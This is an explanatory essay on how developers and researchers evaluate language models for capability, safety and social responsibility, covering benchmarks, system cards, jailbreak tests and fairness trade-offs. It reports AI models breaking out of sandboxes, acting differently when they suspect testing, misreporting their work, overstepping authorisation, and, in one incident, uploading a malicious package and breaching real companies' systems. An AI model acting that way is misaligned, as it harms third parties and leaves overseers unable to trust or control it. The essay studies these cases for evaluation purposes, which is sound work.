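# Safety and Responsibility Alongside Capability in Evaluating and Documenting Large Language Models

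## What capability, safety and responsibility mean in evaluating a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to follow the text it has received. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions, work through problems before answering, and operate tools such as a web browser. They do not program these abilities individually, so they do not know in advance everything a new model can do and have to find out by testing.

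Evaluating a model means giving it tasks and scoring its responses. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which let people compare models. The best-known benchmarks measure skills such as mathematics and programming. Developers now also test for the harm a model might cause and for how it treats people. They disagree with each other and with outside critics about how much weight those tests deserve.

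### Three kinds of evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes one called Harvey LAB-AA, in which each item is a legal assignment. The model receives source documents and a detailed brief. It has to find the relevant facts, apply them to the brief and produce accurate work that meets every requirement. The score is a pass rate, so work that meets nine out of ten requirements presumably fails.

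A safety evaluation tests whether a model could cause or help cause serious harm, through misuse, accident or its own conduct. A typical test for misuse uses jailbreaks, which are prompts that an attacker has written to get around the model's training to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of jailbreaks on biological, violent and cybersecurity topics that the model refused. Half the prompts in each set came from an attacker program that OpenAI had kept out of training, because a model that had only learned to recognise familiar attacks would do worse on those. A harder version lets the attacker read each answer, adjust, and try again up to a set number of times. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. This rule is demanding because even a model that gave no unsafe help in 99% of attempts would have only about a 37% chance (0.99^100)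 of passing a test with 100 attempts, if the attempts were independent.

Some safety tests examine a model's own conduct, such as whether it stays inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it away from everything outside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which could be solved only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. In most of the scenarios, the safe response is to leave the task unsolved, which a capability evaluation would score as a failure.

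A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on jailbreak tests but be useless. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. OpenAI plots it against the safe handling of harmful requests and claims that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessors in both.

A responsibility evaluation is a test or disclosure about a model's effects on people and society, such as bias, privacy, unequal performance, energy use and the labour that went into building it. Some researchers call this "social impact evaluation". For example, an evaluator might give the model the same job application twice, changing only the applicant's name, and compare the two assessments. Such results should usually be reported separately for each group or condition, which is called disaggregated evaluation. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly in English and 65% in Swahili,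 its average over equal numbers of questions is 80%, which doesn't describe its accuracy in either language. Evaluators can't measure the energy and labour used to build a model by prompting it, so the developer has to disclose those figures.

Whether a test counts as safety or responsibility depends partly on how the developer classifies it. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations with users under 18 in six categories, including self-harm and emotional reliance. Most people would call the self-harm items safety tests. Emotional reliance, where a chatbot takes the place of a teenager's friends or family, is at least as much a question of responsibility, because it concerns how a product treats its users. OpenAI lists both under model safety. It reports that Astra scored better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, but warns that the items are hard cases and do not show how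 often such failures occur in ordinary use.

### A skill that is also a hazard

One result can belong to two of these kinds, and skill at finding software flaws is the clearest case. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on a benchmark of 1,829 vulnerabilities that other people had already published. Help Net Security reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of them, while Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards switched off.

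For people who maintain software, a model's ability to find flaws is a welcome capability. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in scans of the Firefox browser. An attacker with the same skill can find the same flaws before anyone repairs them. Anthropic responded by selling one model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is open to all users with cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. In Fable, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests) block work such as writing exploits, and an older model answers instead.

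OpenAI ties the same skill to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or withhold release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company writes that, with the right tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

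A score on published flaws is only indirect evidence of that ability, since the danger comes mostly from flaws nobody has listed yet. Anthropic also relayed a security firm's report that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tried. This is more direct evidence, but it is hard to give the figure much weight because Anthropic did not name the firm.

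Readers also need to know whether a test covers the bare model or the model with its safeguards, because they will misjudge the risk if they confuse the two. Testing the bare model shows roughly what someone could get by bypassing the safeguards, while testing the whole system shows what an ordinary user gets. OpenAI, for example, ran its jailbreak tests without the classifiers that protect the product.

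### Model cards, system cards and staged release

A model card is a structured document, released with a model, that states the model's intended uses, test results and limits. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind describes its cards as a source of essential information, including known limitations and safety performance, and says it may update them.

A system card is a longer report that covers a model as deployed, including its safeguards, its safety tests and the reasons for releasing it. The same model with different safeguards is a different system, so Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model.

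Staged release means making a model available in steps, with time between them to study its effects, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. Restricted release means giving only approved users access to a model or its riskiest functions, and it can last indefinitely. Both require the developer to keep control of the model. A developer gives up that control by publishing open weights, which are the model's parameters in a form that anyone can download, run and modify.

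### What to measure, what to publish, and whether it affects release

A developer with a new model has to decide what to measure, what to publish, and whether the results will affect release. These decisions are separable, since a company can test thoroughly and publish almost nothing, or publish hundreds of pages about a model whose release date was never in doubt. The documents that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI issued for new frontier models in October and November 2026 give a fair picture of current practice.

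The companies measure safety using written frameworks that name the dangers they track. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents in his newsletter thezvi, lists Google's categories as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; manipulation; and machine-learning research together with misalignment (a model's pursuit of ends its developers did not intend). The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to do the research that produces better AI). Neither list includes bias, privacy or energy use. A company may well test for those, but the results don't affect any threshold in these categories.

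Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, also complicates measurement for all three companies because it may change how the model behaves. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, thezvi quotes reasoning in which the model rejects hijacking a compiler because doing so would make it a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. The model behaved well, but its reason might not apply when no researcher was watching.

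Google documented Gemini 4 Argon in a model card and a separate safety and security report. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists the card with the date 13 October 2026. The card is 14 pages long and the report is 217, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). Mowshowitz welcomed the long report but found it frustrating, because many scores came without enough explanation to interpret them. He also complained that Google switched between two older Gemini models as the point of comparison, so that Argon always came out ahead.

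Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November with a single system card for both, which thezvi quotes extensively. OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card on 17 November, covering GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Developers can revise these cards after release. According to the GPT-6 Astra card's change log, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publication because it had found a mistake in its test setup.

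Most of the testing behind these documents is first-party evaluation, which is testing by the model's developer. The late-2026 cards also contain some third-party evaluation, which is testing by anyone else. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, both tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. First-party and third-party results sometimes differ. OpenAI's own biological tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, but an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, as thezvi notes in a review of the card.

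The third decision is the one that affects users. Results can lead a developer to add safeguards, narrow access, delay a model or withhold it, and OpenAI did all four within about three months. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI slowed the model's release to add safety testing after determining that it might reach the Critical threshold. When the model came out in September, a limited set of organisations received it first. OpenAI had already announced that the most advanced cybersecurity functions would start with a group of testers.

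OpenAI then withheld its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from the public altogether. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to the user, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between staying in scope and persisting with difficult tasks, and GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the episode as evidence that its safety requirements slow its releases.

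OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it placed the model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and at High, the next threshold down, for both biology and self-improvement. The company added safeguards and tightened access to the more permissive versions. OpenAI also reported, in a passage thezvi quotes, that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work, which sounds close to one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. Google likewise released Argon with new mitigations, after finding that it could not rule out that the unprotected model approached thresholds in cybersecurity and biology. In these releases, the companies responded to dangerous capabilities by adding protections and narrowing access, while the one model a company withheld, GPT-6.1 Astra, had fallen short on conduct.

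Whether a result has crossed a threshold can be a judgement call. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of the company's own AI research. The company estimated a factor of 1.88 for Mythos 5.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and concluded that the model fell short. Mowshowitz objected in thezvi that an interval reaching well past 2 cannot support a confident "no". A day after the release, Anthropic updated the filing that companies make before selling shares to the public, stating that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met the threshold.

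### Where people disagree

Some people think safety and responsibility should count as much as capability, so nobody should call a model good, or release it, based on capability alone. Opponents doubt that the available tests measure anything distinct enough to justify making safety and responsibility core criteria, and they worry about the downsides of added caution. Advocates of outside testing think who applies the criteria matters more than the choice of criteria, since a developer that tests its own product has an interest in the result.

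Evidence could help answer several of the disputed questions. The most basic is whether safety can be measured separately from capability. If safety scores rise simply because models get more capable, a developer can present general progress as progress in safety, which critics call safetywashing. Other questions are what developers leave out of model cards, whether a system card gives outsiders enough information to check its claims, and whether anyone acts differently after reading one. People also disagree about whether staged and restricted release reduces harm or only postpones it, and whether the law should require safety documentation that companies have so far produced mostly by choice.

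## The case for judging safety and responsibility alongside capability

People who want safety and responsibility judged alongside capability give several largely independent reasons. Some justify publishing more test results, while others would justify keeping a model off the market.

### Reasons for measuring more than capability

One reason to judge safety and responsibility alongside capability is that developers compete on benchmarks, so they tend to improve whatever the benchmarks measure. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) applies this argument to energy use. It cites a survey of papers from three AI conferences in 2018 and 2019, in which most papers claimed better accuracy as their main contribution and none claimed better efficiency. It also cites an estimate that one technique for English-to-German translation added about $150,000 in computing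 costs for a gain of 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality. A ranking by BLEU alone would reward that gain without accounting for the added cost.

The survey shows that researchers pursued accuracy when their field rewarded it. It seems likely that a second score would have changed what they pursued if reviewers or customers had paid attention to it, but the survey doesn't show this.

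Another reason is that users cannot test a model's safety themselves. Anyone can find out in an afternoon whether a chatbot is useful for their work, but rare harmful failures are much harder to find. If a model gives a harmful answer to one risky prompt in 1,000, a person would have to send about 3,000 such prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

A model may also harm people who don't use it. Bender and colleagues asked whether it was fair for residents of the Maldives, a country threatened by rising seas, to suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi, their language. Those residents can't protect themselves by choosing a different product. Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2021, 2023) and Irene Solaiman and colleagues (2023) extended this concern to a wide range of social harms that they thought evaluators should examine.

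A high capability score may be a sign of danger. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, restricted access to models because of their skill at finding software flaws. Toby Shevlane and colleagues based a 2023 proposal to test models for extreme risks on this link between capability and danger. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) provides milder evidence. It found that the models that reproduced the most copyrighted text word for word were also among the most accurate. The largest models were also good at writing realistic headlines in support of a given claim, which would help a propagandist. A ranking by accuracy alone would have put some of the riskier models near the top.

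Averages can also hide failures that affect particular groups. Liang and colleagues measured how well OPT, a model from Meta, predicted tweets in two varieties of English, using bits per byte, where lower is better. OPT scored 1.506 on White English and 2.114 on African American English, about 40% worse, although it was the best model they tested on that dataset.

Measuring accuracy separately for each group can miss disparities that appear when the inputs change slightly. When OPT classified online comments as toxic or not, its accuracy was 51.3% on comments that mentioned Black people and 50.8% on those that mentioned White people, where guessing would get about 50%. Liang and colleagues then made small changes to the comments, such as typing errors, and counted an answer as correct only if OPT got every version right. Accuracy fell to 8.8% on comments that mentioned Black people and 24.3%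 on those that mentioned White people.

Finally, some faults are easier to fix before release. Bender and colleagues warned of "documentation debt", a backlog of undocumented training data that becomes harder to document as it grows. They recommended budgeting for documentation at the start of a project and collecting only as much data as the team could document. They also wanted developers to consider environmental impact and financial cost first, which makes sense because the energy used in training can't be recovered.

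The saving probably varies a lot between faults. A developer that hosts its own model can add a filter the day after launch, but one that has published the model's weights can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

### HELM's grid of scenarios and metrics

HELM, the benchmark that Liang and colleagues built at Stanford, was the first large attempt to put these ideas into practice. Earlier benchmarks mostly measured accuracy on useful tasks, while separate datasets covered problems such as toxic language. HELM's designers wanted to measure every criterion on the same tasks so that criteria other than accuracy would not become "second-class citizens to accuracy".

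"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" uses 16 core scenarios, each combining a task, a subject area and a language, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews in English. It pairs each scenario with seven kinds of metric.

| Metric | What HELM measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The usual score for the task, averaged over the test items |
| Calibration | The gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right |
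| Robustness | Accuracy on the worst of several altered versions of each item, for example with typing errors |
| Fairness | The same worst-case accuracy when the alterations change the dialect, or the race or gender of people in the text; also accuracy by group where the data allow |
| Bias | How unevenly the model's own text mentions different groups or links them to stereotyped words |
| Toxicity | The share of the model's texts that an automated detector flags as toxic |
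| Efficiency | Energy use and carbon emissions in training, and running time in use |

If a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 sentences a 0.7 probability of being toxic, about 700 of them should be toxic. If a model's texts contain five male words and two female words, the shares are 5/7 and 2/7. Each differs from an even split by 0.214, so the bias score is 0.214. This score treats equal mention as the ideal, which is debatable for some subjects, and the designers allowed for other reference points.

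Liang and colleagues filled 98 of the grid's 112 cells (16 × 7), or 87.5%. Most of the empty cells made no sense to fill. For example, a model that only picks an answer from a list writes no text that could be toxic. The team left the rest empty because it doubted the measurements would be valid.

The HELM team also chose the metrics in the grid by feasibility. It collected 32 desirable properties from the topics that AI conferences list, and kept mainly those that anyone could measure by prompting a model and reading its output. It left out privacy, security and accountability because measuring them requires knowing how developers built a model or how people use it. It kept training energy, but had to rely on developers' figures or estimate it from the number of processors, their power draw and the hours of training. HELM therefore gave equal treatment to the properties that outsiders could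 measure, which aren't necessarily the most important ones.

HELM's clearest success was testing models on the same scenarios. Before it, developers and researchers had tested the average model on 17.9% of the core scenarios. Liang and colleagues raised this to 96.0% by running 30 models from 12 organisations. This took about $38,000 in commercial access fees and 19,500 hours of processor time. The earlier figure was low partly because they chose several scenarios on which nobody had tested any model. But they also found that the original papers for two major models, Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model, had no test dataset in common, which is hard to defend.

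Running every model under the same conditions also mattered. OPT's accuracy on a commonsense test was 79.1% when the team scored each possible answer separately and 30.2% when the prompt listed all the options together. The better format differed between models, so even a uniform procedure favours some of them.

HELM ranks models by head-to-head win rate, separately for each metric. The win rate is the share of comparisons, over all scenarios and all other models, in which a model has the higher score. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 won more than 90% of its comparisons on accuracy. Win rates make it possible to combine tasks scored on different scales, but they count a narrow win as much as a large one.

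Liang and colleagues did not combine the metrics into one ranking. They argued that a model is rarely better than another on everything, so calling it better overall means deciding how much each criterion matters, which depends on the user. They conceded that single figures are useful and compared them to GDP and calorie counts.

Some of the metrics conflicted. T0++, an openly available model, was the most toxic in head-to-head comparisons but among the three with the least gender bias. OpenAI's davinci was among the four most biased but also among the less toxic. Calibration improved as accuracy rose on one commonsense test and worsened as accuracy rose on another.

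Liang and colleagues found that accuracy, robustness and fairness rose and fell together, partly because they had measured robustness and fairness as forms of accuracy. This leaves open whether such metrics add much to a capability score, which is the problem behind the charge of safetywashing.

Bias, which they measured differently, did not follow the same pattern. Models that scored better on fairness tended to write text with more gender bias, with an average correlation above 0.5. This can happen because a model can answer questions about women as accurately as questions about men and still write mostly about men. BBQ, a separate test of social stereotypes, includes questions that don't give enough information to settle the answer. On those questions, only the three most accurate models showed bias that matched prejudices common in society.

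These models date from 2022 or earlier, and the particular correlations may not hold for current ones, but conflicts between goals seem to persist. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites recent studies in which training meant to improve one aspect of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse.

### What HELM's successors do

HELM has since grown into a family of leaderboards, including one for Arabic (Stanford CRFM, *HELM Arabic*, 2025) and one for safety, which dates from November 2024. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) explained that capability testing had become fairly standard while safety testing had not. They cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers of leading models had used only 12 by March 2024.

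HELM Safety combines five existing benchmarks. BBQ covers discrimination, and SimpleSafetyTests consists of 100 plainly harmful requests. HarmBench and Anthropic's collection of attacks test how well models resist attempts to get harmful answers. XSTest mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, so it also penalises models for refusing harmless requests. The overall score is the mean of the five.

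HELM Safety thus departs from the original grid. It measures safety on special datasets, a practice Liang and colleagues had criticised, and produces the single ranking they had declined to give. Ranking models by their mean score is simpler, but the mean can hide a weak area. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, was among the best models on HarmBench but did poorly on BBQ.

The ranking also depends on how hard testers try to get around a model's safeguards. Kaiyom and colleagues reran HarmBench on nine models with automated jailbreaks, which add text that looks like nonsense to a person. Scores fell by 25.9% on average, but the drop varied widely between models. Claude 3 Haiku scored higher than GPT-4o mini on the ordinary prompts (0.913 to 0.849) but lower on the jailbreaks (0.625 to 0.765).

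The leaderboard has since grown from 24 models to 81, but part of it no longer separates them well. On its pages for *XSTest* and the *Anthropic Red Team* set of attacks, the Stanford AIMS Lab marks both as saturated, meaning that scores have bunched near the top.

AILuminate comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that grew out of benchmarks for computing speed. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe a test of chatbots in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, hate, privacy and weapons. It gives each chatbot a grade that a non-expert can use to decide whether to buy or release it. A group of specially trained models labels each response as violating or not violating the rules. The score S is the percentage of violating responses, and most grades depend on the ratio

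S* = S of the tested system ÷ S of a reference system.

A ratio to the reference score of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". The reference score is the worse score of the two best-scoring systems that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed standard of at most 0.1% violating responses, which no system had reached when Ghosh and colleagues wrote.

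Most of the grades are therefore relative. An unchanged chatbot can drop from "Good" to "Fair" as small open models improve, which keeps pressure on developers. But a buyer who reads "Good" learns only how the chatbot compares with others, and has to look up the score to find out how often it fails.

The overall grade pools responses from all 12 categories, so it can hide a serious failure in one of them. Suppose each category has the same number of prompts and the reference system has a 2% violation rate in every category. A chatbot with no violations in 11 categories and a 12% violation rate in the other would have an overall rate of 1%. That is half the reference rate, which is graded "Very Good", but its rate in the bad category is six times the reference rate, which is graded "Poor". AILuminate also publishes a grade for each hazard, and these are a better starting point for buyers.

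Developers have a reason to game a benchmark that buyers trust. According to MLCommons, AILuminate has, in each language, 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for official tests. Ghosh and colleagues add that the organisers keep details of the grading models secret and can permanently ban a system if its developer breaks the rules, for example by tuning it to refuse the tested topics.

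AILuminate covers fewer aspects of responsibility than HELM did. Version 1.0 has categories for hate, defamation and privacy, but it omits bias and environmental impact. Each test is a single prompt and response, so the benchmark misses harms that build up over a long conversation. It also leaves out expert attackers, who Ghosh and colleagues expected would get unsafe answers much more often.

MLCommons has started to fill the last of these gaps with a draft jailbreak benchmark. It reports that none of the 39 models it tested did as well under attack as on the ordinary safety test. In the text-only part of the draft, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, three systems earned "Very Good" and none earned "Excellent". MLCommons withheld the systems' names, so buyers can't yet use the results to choose between products.

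### An average or a minimum standard

Judging safety alongside capability can mean averaging the two, so that strength in one makes up for weakness in the other. It can also mean setting a minimum for safety that no amount of capability can offset.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 80 | 87.5 | B |
| Capability 0.8, safety 0.2 | 86 | 83 | A |
| Safety of at least 90 | Excluded | Allowed | B |

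Under a weighted average, A wins if capability has a weight above 5/7 (about 0.71), B wins if the weight is lower, and the models tie at exactly 5/7. The minimum excludes A whatever the weights.

Another weakness of averages is that they combine points of safety and capability, which are not comparable units. If a safety score is the percentage of harmless responses, a fall from 99.9 to 99.0 means ten times as many harmful ones. In an equally weighted average, a 0.9-point gain in capability would cancel out that fall.

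A minimum has its own problems. Someone has to choose the number, and developers gain nothing by going above it. Measurement error also matters most near the line. Ghosh and colleagues warn that AILuminate's margin of error can span more than one grade, largely because the grading models label too many responses as unsafe. (The same tendency affects the reference system, which cancels much of the error.)

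Passing doesn't show that a model is safe, either. Kaiyom and colleagues say their scores can reveal ways in which a model is unsafe but can't certify it as safe. It is still reasonable to reject models that fall below a minimum based on tests like these.

The argument from incentives supports publishing scores but not setting a minimum. If developers improve what others measure, a published score should be enough to make them compete, and it keeps rewarding progress after a minimum would have been met. The argument that users cannot test models also mostly supports publication, because buyers with good figures can apply their own weights or minimum. But publishing a score does little for people who are harmed by a product they didn't choose, unless someone else acts on the score, so their case supports a required minimum.

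The point about averages supports publishing results for each group and each hazard. Requiring a minimum result for each one also depends on a moral premise, that good service to most people can't make up for bad treatment of a few. Many people would accept that premise for a model that screens job applicants but reject it for one that suggests recipes.

The argument that faults are cheaper to fix early is mainly about when to test. It gives developers a reason to look for problems before release, but it doesn't establish which problems should stop the release. It comes closest to supporting a minimum standard for release in the case of open weights, because a developer can't recall them.

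The strongest argument for a minimum safety score is that capability can itself be dangerous. If safety and capability are averaged, the skill that makes a model hazardous also raises its score, so poor safeguards are offset most in the most dangerous model. But a single minimum for all models would be crude. In a pilot test with images, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open systems were "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the harmful requests. A weak model with poor safeguards may do little damage, while a much more capable one with the same safeguards could do a great deal, so the minimum should rise with capability. Developers' capability thresholds work roughly this way.

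## The case against making safety and responsibility core criteria

A minimum safety score makes sense only if safety is a property of the model itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, it is not. Other critics accept that testers can score a model but object to the values behind the scores or to the burden that safety measures place on users. Some doubt that safety needs separate attention, because more capable models already make fewer harmful mistakes.

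### Whether safety belongs to the model or to its use

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, write mainly about misuse. Their central example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. In their own small tests, language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the text of such an email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open the attached file, as honest office emails do every day. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never receives, so a developer could not reliably prevent its model from writing phishing emails without preventing it from writing emails at all.

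They find the same pattern with biological weapons and propaganda. Most of the questions someone would ask while making a biological weapon concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model guaranteed not to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. A model that refused to write falsehoods would still summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add the misleading framing afterwards.

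Some critics of these criteria conclude that most defences against misuse should be outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites catch phishing whether a person or a program wrote it. A company that hosts a model can also look for abuse afterwards. This is easier than judging each request as it arrives, because one account may have sent hundreds of requests that together reveal what its owner is doing.

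The essay allows some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to produce them. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed intimate images of people who had not consented as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether someone has consented. They still thought it was reasonable for developers to block all nude images, since users lose much less from that than from a ban on emails. This concedes that a refusal can be worthwhile even when the model lacks context, as long as the refused category is narrow and the harm is serious.

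Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This seems right. The phishing argument shows that a model often can't distinguish good uses of its output from bad ones, but it doesn't show that all models are equally useful to an attacker. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that in a test of multi-stage hacking operations, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of the challenges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%, and an early version of the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3%. Testers can measure that difference without knowing any attacker's intentions.

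Narayanan and Kapoor thought red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, should be used to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They objected to using it to decide whether anyone could misuse a model, because someone always can.

Their essay also dates from when most people used language models to produce text. Many models now work as agents. Software called a scaffold connects them to tools, so they can run programs and operate websites themselves. An agent can cause harm that its user never wanted, and the user's hidden purpose doesn't explain that harm.

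Anthropic's assessment of four security incidents from 2026 comes close to an experiment on this question. In each incident, a Claude model taking part in a hacking exercise broke into other organisations' real systems. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

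Anthropic then put different models through the same simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also restarted the original runs partway through with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in another of the incidents, became much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 continued when Anthropic made it clearer that the target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

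Conduct therefore depended on both the model and the context. Context changed some models' behaviour more than others', and that sensitivity is a property of the model. The simulated results need some caution because the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for defences outside the model.

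Many safety tests describe a situation to a bare model and ask what it would do, rather than testing an agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that is about to be replaced. A questionnaire would explain that the company will retire the model tomorrow and that the model could secretly copy itself, then ask whether it would. An agent in the same position would receive colleagues' lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about an upgrade. None of this would state that the upgrade meant the agent's own replacement, or list copying itself as an option.

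Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that answers to a questionnaire are unlikely to represent what an agent would do, though they concede that their evidence is preliminary. If they are right, a safety score needs a description of the tools, instructions and safeguards the model had during the test.

### Whose values a responsibility test follows

Even a perfectly repeatable test needs someone to decide what counts as a good result. Most people don't want a chatbot to help make nerve gas, but they disagree about what makes an answer biased, offensive or politically balanced. Pluralists think many of these disagreements are reasonable, so a single responsibility score would present one group's answer as a technical finding. The people choosing that answer would mostly work for companies and universities in a few rich countries, while people use the models almost everywhere.

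Committing to pluralism doesn't settle what to measure, either, because a model could do well on one version of it and badly on another. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three versions. A model asked whether assisted dying is acceptable could set out the range of reasonable views, answer from whichever perspective the user requested, or match the distribution of opinion in a population. In the third case, if 60% of a country approved, about 60% of the model's answers would be in favor.

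Fairness has a similar problem, which more research can't remove because it is mathematical. Suppose a model moderates 100 comments from each of two groups, and the groups break the rules at different rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that break the rules | 50 | 20 |
| Rule-breaking comments removed | 40 | 16 |
| Acceptable comments removed | 10 | 4 |
| Share of removals that were correct | 80% | 80% |
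| Share of rule-breaking comments removed | 80% | 80% |
| Share of acceptable comments removed | 20% | 5% |

Two of these percentages are the same for both groups, but people in group A who follow the rules are four times as likely to lose a comment as those in the other group (10 of 50, compared with 4 of 80). Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this kind of conflict is unavoidable when groups differ in their underlying rates and the predictions are imperfect. Making the last row equal would make at least one of the two rows above it unequal. Somebody has to decide which inequality matters most, and they can't settle that by measuring accuracy.

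The dispute over values reached US policy in July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to the order, some developers had put diversity ahead of accuracy. Its example was a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. The order told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It also listed unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that developers should not build into models. Those concepts motivate many bias tests, so a change that improves a model's score on such a test could make the model more biased in the view of the order's supporters. But the order has the same difficulty as the tests, because people also disagree about what neutrality requires.

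The best reply is that developers can publish results by group without declaring which result is acceptable. In the moderation example, the developer could publish the whole table. Readers who thought removals should be equally reliable for everyone would see that they were, while those who cared most about rule-abiding users would see a problem. The executive order leaves room for this approach, because it lets sellers disclose ideological judgements in their models through material such as evaluations.

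A test of political balance in Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) shows why separate figures help. Another Claude model grades answers to 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair asking for the same thing from opposite political perspectives. Without added instructions, Sonnet 5.5 gave both sides answers of similar depth and quality in 97.9% of cases, up from 86.2% for Sonnet 5. But it acknowledged other points of view slightly less often, in 41.4% of cases, down from 45.7%. A combined score would hide the fact that this is a large improvement to someone who thinks balance means helping both sides equally, but a small step back to someone who thinks a balanced answer should mention the other side.

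Publishing results by group still involves some value judgement, because the developer chooses the groups. A test that contrasts Democratic and Republican requests about healthcare won't be much use to a reader in India. But a published table shows which groups were chosen, and critics can rerun the test with different ones. They can do much less with a single score whose weights someone else chose.

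### What safety costs in usefulness and time

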